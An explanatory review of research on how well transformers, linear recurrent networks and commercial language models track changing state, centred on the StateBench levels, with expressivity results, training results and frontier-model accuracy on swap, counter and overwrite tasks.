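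At level 3, repeating an operation can return a variable to its starting value. If x returns to 0 after 99, for example, adding 5 twenty times brings it back to where it started. The counter works like a two-dial odometer in which the units dial moves the tens dial each time it passes zero. Each dial breaks down into a counter modulo 2 and a counter modulo 5. At level 4, swaps among five or more variables can produce the group A5, which no chain of counters and memory cells can reproduce.

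The difficulty level depends on the number of variables as well as the kind of update. StateBench uses 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables. Permutations of up to four objects form solvable groups, so only the items with 8 or 16 variables require level 4.

### One sequence in four versions

Each StateBench item starts as a level 4 sequence that mixes swaps with assignments of new constants. The researchers then rewrite it for the other levels. The table shows how a swap of a and c would look at each level if a starts at 8, c at 10 and a temporary variable, TMP, at 81. Additions are modulo 100.

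| Level | Three updates | a and c afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | `TMP = a`, `a = c`, `c = TMP` | 10 and 8 |
| 3 | `TMP = TMP + 27`, `a = a + 2`, `c = c + 98` | 10 and 8 |
| 2 | `TMP = 8`, `a = 10`, `c = 8` | 10 and 8 |
| 1 | `TMP = 81`, `a = 8`, `c = 10` | 8 and 10 |

All four versions have the same number of variables and updates, so differences in accuracy should mostly come from the kind of update. At level 1, any assignment to `a` gives its value. At level 2, a model has to find the last assignment to `a`. At level 3, it has to find the last constant assigned to `a` and add up the later changes, but it can ignore the other variables. It has to follow values from one variable to another only at level 4.

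### What each architecture can represent

The S5 limit on transformers concerns only level 4. Some networks have limits at lower levels, depending on how precisely they compute.

| Network | Precision | What it can track at every length |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with ordinary attention | fixed number of bits | exactly level 1 |
| Transformer with ordinary attention | fixed, but higher for the sums inside attention | some of level 2 |
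| Transformer with idealised attention | bits grow with the logarithm of the length | exactly level 3, if TC0 and NC1 differ |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from 0 to 1 | fixed number of bits | all of level 2 and some of level 3 |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | fixed number of bits | all four levels |

Idealised attention uses only the best-matching positions. Ordinary attention with the same logarithmic precision can't go beyond level 3 unless TC0 equals NC1, but it's not known whether it can solve every level 3 task. The first row also depends on how the network rounds its sums. With standard floating-point addition from left to right, a fixed-precision transformer can solve some level 2 tasks too.

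Tracking a memory cell takes only one layer of Gated DeltaNet, which can overwrite a stored value directly. A transformer with idealised attention also needs only one layer, but it has to find the most recent write. Each key contains a number that increases with position, so the head picks the last match. The number needs enough bits to distinguish all the positions.

The idealised transformer needs eight layers to implement a counter modulo a prime p. One head for each amount from 0 to p − 1 counts how often the text adds that amount. The network then takes each count modulo p, multiplies it by the amount and adds up the results. A solvable task with k basic parts, r of which are counters, needs k + 7r layers.

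The second row matters in practice because this type of transformer can solve the same tasks as C-RASP, the language Kraus and colleagues used to predict which tasks transformers learn in a way that extends to longer inputs. If that prediction is right, transformers that answer immediately should fail on some long level 2 tasks, which involve no counters or swaps.

### Counting parity by rounding

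Grazzi and colleagues proved that linear recurrent networks with only non-negative eigenvalues can't compute parity, but their proof assumes exact multiplication. The StateBench paper gives a counterexample for networks that round after each multiplication.

The network's memory holds two numbers, both multiples of 1/25. Each time the light switch flips, it uses β = 1 and k = (−3, 4)/5, which gives

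A = I − kkᵀ = (1/25) × [16, 12; 12, 9].

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0 and 1. In units of 1/25, the memory starts at 9 and 8, and the network rounds each product to the nearest whole number before adding.

| Flip | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.76 + 3.84 becomes 6 + 4 = 10 | 4.32 + 2.88 becomes 4 + 3 = 7 |
| 2 | 6.40 + 3.36 becomes 6 + 3 = 9 | 4.80 + 2.52 becomes 5 + 3 = 8 |

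Two flips return the memory to its starting values, so it alternates forever. A later layer can distinguish odd from even by the difference between the two numbers, which is 3 or 1. Without rounding, the first flip would change the memory to 9.6 and 7.2, and later flips would not change it.

The paper gives a similar example with rounding to two decimal places. It also proves that a more general linear network can compute parity without rounding if it multiplies two suitable matrices per token, even though both have only positive eigenvalues. These examples show that such networks exist, but not that training finds them.

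### Networks trained on StateBench

The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates, then tested them on sequences of up to 64,000.

| Network | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without position numbers | fails just beyond the training lengths | fails on longer sequences | doesn't fully learn the training lengths |
| Transformer with rotary position encoding | works up to about 10 times the training length | fails on longer sequences | doesn't fully learn the training lengths |
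| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from 0 to 1 | works at every length tested | works at every length tested | fails just beyond the training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | works at every length tested | works at every length tested | works up to about 10 times the training length |

Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet performed much like their recurrent part. Ten times the training length is about 2,500 updates.

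In theory, a suitable transformer can track level 1 at every length, so the transformers' failure on longer sequences must come from what they learned. Similarly, Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can represent the level 4 task at every length, but it learned a solution that fails on sequences of more than a few thousand updates.

The non-negative version unexpectedly succeeded at level 3. The rounding example shows that such a network can count in a circle, but the researchers didn't report looking inside the trained networks, which may count in some other way. The non-negative version's success also means that solving additions modulo 100 no longer implies that a network has negative eigenvalues.

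### Pretrained models and the effect of wording

Ordinary training on text gave much weaker results. The researchers tested Olmo 3 and its hybrid version, each with 7 billion parameters, along with several smaller models. The models had to pick the right final state out of five, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

At level 1, almost all the models did well. At level 2, the 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90%, and accuracy fell as the sequences got longer. At level 4, every model did no better than chance at every length. The hybrid has the negative eigenvalues needed for swaps, so its architecture doesn't explain its failure at level 4.

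These results use the wording, out of six, on which each model did best. The same sequence could appear as code, as instructions for filling in a spreadsheet, as cubes to paint, as people moving between rooms, as coloured status lights, or as "magic numbers" hidden in an essay. The last imitates RULER, a common test of finding facts in long texts. Small models were almost perfect on level 1 sequences in the RULER style but close to chance when the same sequences were written as spreadsheet instructions. Larger models also did better on long sequences when these were in the RULER style.

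Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, found that wording can matter even when a separate program combines the updates. Lee trained a small classifier to read individual updates from a model's internal vectors and passed its readings to that program. After training on two StateBench wordings, the classifier did no better than chance on the spreadsheet version. A model that seems unable to track state in one wording may therefore have failed to recognise the updates.

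### Frontier models and the output limit

StateBench also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had to write the final state themselves. All four did well at levels 1 and 2. At levels 3 and 4, their accuracy fell to chance when the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The paper doesn't report the models' reasoning effort, output limit, or access to tools. These details matter because written steps take up space. Lee reran parts of the benchmark on three of the models with a limit of 16,384 output tokens and the default reasoning effort. The table gives the results out of 30 items.

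| Model | Level and input length | Correct | Hit the limit | Correct with 65,536 tokens and high effort | Correct when writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, 32,000 tokens | 17 | 13 | not tested | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4, 32,000 tokens | 4 | 24 | not tested | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3, 32,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4, 32,000 tokens | 0 | 4 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3, 16,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
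| GPT-6 Luna | 4, 16,000 tokens | 2 | 0 | 2 | 24 |

Claude Opus 5.5 got every level 3 item right that it finished, so its errors there came only from running out of tokens. It finished too few level 4 items to support a conclusion. GPT-6 Sol and Luna usually finished before reaching the token limit and still gave the wrong answer, and quadrupling the limit hardly helped them.

When the models only had to list the updates and a separate program combined them, they got 29 or 30 of the 30 items right in every row, so reading the updates was not the main difficulty. The models also did well when they wrote and ran their own code, so a test without tools is weak evidence of how the same model would do as a coding agent.

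Lee also wrote a simpler swap test, in which five people change rooms and every line has its own number. With 1,000 swaps and no tools, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five documents right. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon got four, Grok 4.7 got one, and four other models got none. One of the five documents ended with everyone back in their original room, so a model could get it right without tracking anything.

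The successful models wrote at length. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, used about 25,000 reasoning tokens on 1,000 swaps, more than the limit in Lee's StateBench runs allowed. The line numbers may also have helped by letting a model keep its place, as Kraus and colleagues' signposts do. Most StateBench wordings have no line numbers.

### How many swaps models can follow

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured the length at which 33 models fail to track swaps. Four coloured objects start in four places, and each line of the text swaps the objects in two of those places. The model must then give the location of one of the objects from the last swap. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The models had no tools and could write at most 8,192 tokens.

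Dai and Fan increased the number of swaps and estimated the point at which answers went from mostly right to mostly wrong. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Model | Swaps with reasoning off | Swaps with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 131 | at least 328 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | at least 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | at least 700 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | about 31 |
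| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 550 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 5 | not available |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | not available |

"At least" means that the model reached the output limit before its tracking clearly broke down. Reasoning increased the number of swaps that models could track in 12 of the 13 models tested with and without it, with a median gain of 4.6 times. This gain is approximate because many of the results with reasoning on are lower bounds or uncertain estimates.

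The high figures for the Claude models with reasoning off may overstate how well they track swaps internally. The prompt asked for a single number, but the scoring also accepted a longer reply if it ended with the right one, so a model could have worked through the swaps in its visible answer. The very low figures are easier to interpret, since the models with those figures evidently neither tracked the swaps internally nor wrote them out successfully.

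Near and beyond the length at which they failed, the models still reported the last swap correctly 89% of the time. When the prompt gave them the current positions, they answered 96% of the questions correctly. So they could read the text and understand the question but had lost track of the positions. Qwen3.6-35B with reasoning off often gave the object's starting position.

Dai and Fan used activation patching on Gemma-4-26B to see where its immediate answers came from. They took two histories that differed only in the first of two swaps and copied the vectors for the second swap's line from one to the other. Depending on the version of the task, the model then gave the other history's positions in 28% to 59% of cases, compared with 13% to 39% when the researchers copied back its own vectors. The vectors at the second swap therefore carry some information about the overall state. When the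 researchers turned reasoning on for histories where the patch had changed the answer, the model went through the swaps again and got 38 of 39 right despite the patch.

Reasoning helps less when updates all look the same. In Dai and Fan's main test, models count identical items in a row. In half of the measurements, the model broke down at 50 items or fewer. In none did it get past 627, and reasoning typically made no difference. A model can note its total after the 40th item, but it can't easily find the 41st when every item looks the same.

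Lee measured the effect of reasoning on a harder task, in which every update can be any permutation in S5. Without visible reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B tracked two permutations correctly in only 3 of 100 tests. It usually just answered with the last permutation. With reasoning, it got 96 right. It was also perfect at 8, 16 and 32 permutations, and gave the right final state in 24 of 25 tests at 64. At 256 permutations, it got every step right in one of four tests. It used about 240 tokens for each permutation, roughly ten times as many as Claude Opus 5.5 used for each swap of two people.

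### Overwritten values and long logs

Other tests from autumn 2026 support the division between the easier and harder levels. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared simple overwriting with updates that depend on one another. With simple overwriting, GPT-5 and Gemini gave a variable's current value in all 36 tests, even after 256 old values. GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of the 36.

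The harder case was a log of 2,048 operations that moved parcels between 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the parcel in a given slot 9 times out of 40, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 18 times. Claude reached its output limit on 9 other questions. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when the prompt gave the current contents of the slots.

Guo and colleagues also examined why weaker models return old values. In dialogues where Qwen2.5-7B gave an outdated preference, a linear probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 85%. The model's attention favoured the old values more strongly in these cases than when it answered correctly. Their explanation is that many old values together can outweigh the current one, even if none does so alone. If the current value gets ten times as much attention as each old one, its share is 10/19, or about 53%, when there are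 nine old values, but only 10/74, or about 14%, when there are 64. This is a practical version of the difficulty with level 2, where attention has to pick out the last write from a growing number of earlier ones.

Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested longer inputs in *LEAPS*, with tasks such as following balls under shuffled cups. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and other commercial models at medium reasoning effort and told them not to rely on code. With inputs of 512,000 tokens, the models often did no better than simple baselines such as guessing, although they were almost perfect at finding facts in texts of the same length.

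Yen and colleagues usually gave reasoning models about 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning. For some open models they raised the limit to 32,000 and saw no further improvement. They conclude that more thinking does not help, but even 32,000 tokens may be too few for these inputs. A Qwen 3.5 model ran out of space while writing the 817th item in its list of swaps. Models therefore can't track such long sequences with so few tokens, but it's unclear how they would do with enough space to write every relevant step.

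### How many steps affect the answer

Whether levels 3 and 4 matter in practice depends on what real programs do. StateBench examines this using sensitivity, the fraction of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final output. For example, in `a = 3`, `a = 7`, `a = a + 1`, changing the value at the first step has no effect because the second step overwrites it. Changing it at the second or third step affects the output, so the sensitivity is two thirds.

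In StateBench, the median sensitivity is 0.08 at levels 1 and 2, 0.76 at level 3 and 0.75 at level 4. This difference is expected in theory, because the share of steps that matter in level 1 and 2 tasks shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer, whereas in tasks with counters or swaps it can stay above a fixed level. Within level 4, trained networks did worse on the more sensitive sequences. Starting training with less sensitive sequences barely helped, except for a small gain in transformers with rotary position encoding.

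The researchers then wrote out the loops in CRUXEval's short Python functions line by line and measured each function's sensitivity. Most functions had either very low or very high sensitivity. The researchers take this as evidence that understanding ordinary code requires tracking at levels 3 and 4.

This goes somewhat beyond the measurement. The link between sensitivity and counters applies to tasks whose number of states stays fixed as the sequence grows, not to single short programs. A function that adds one letter to a string at every step has high sensitivity because each letter appears in the output, but it doesn't count in a circle or swap values. The high-sensitivity group does show that the output of many ordinary functions depends on most of their steps, so a model can't predict it just by finding the last assignment.
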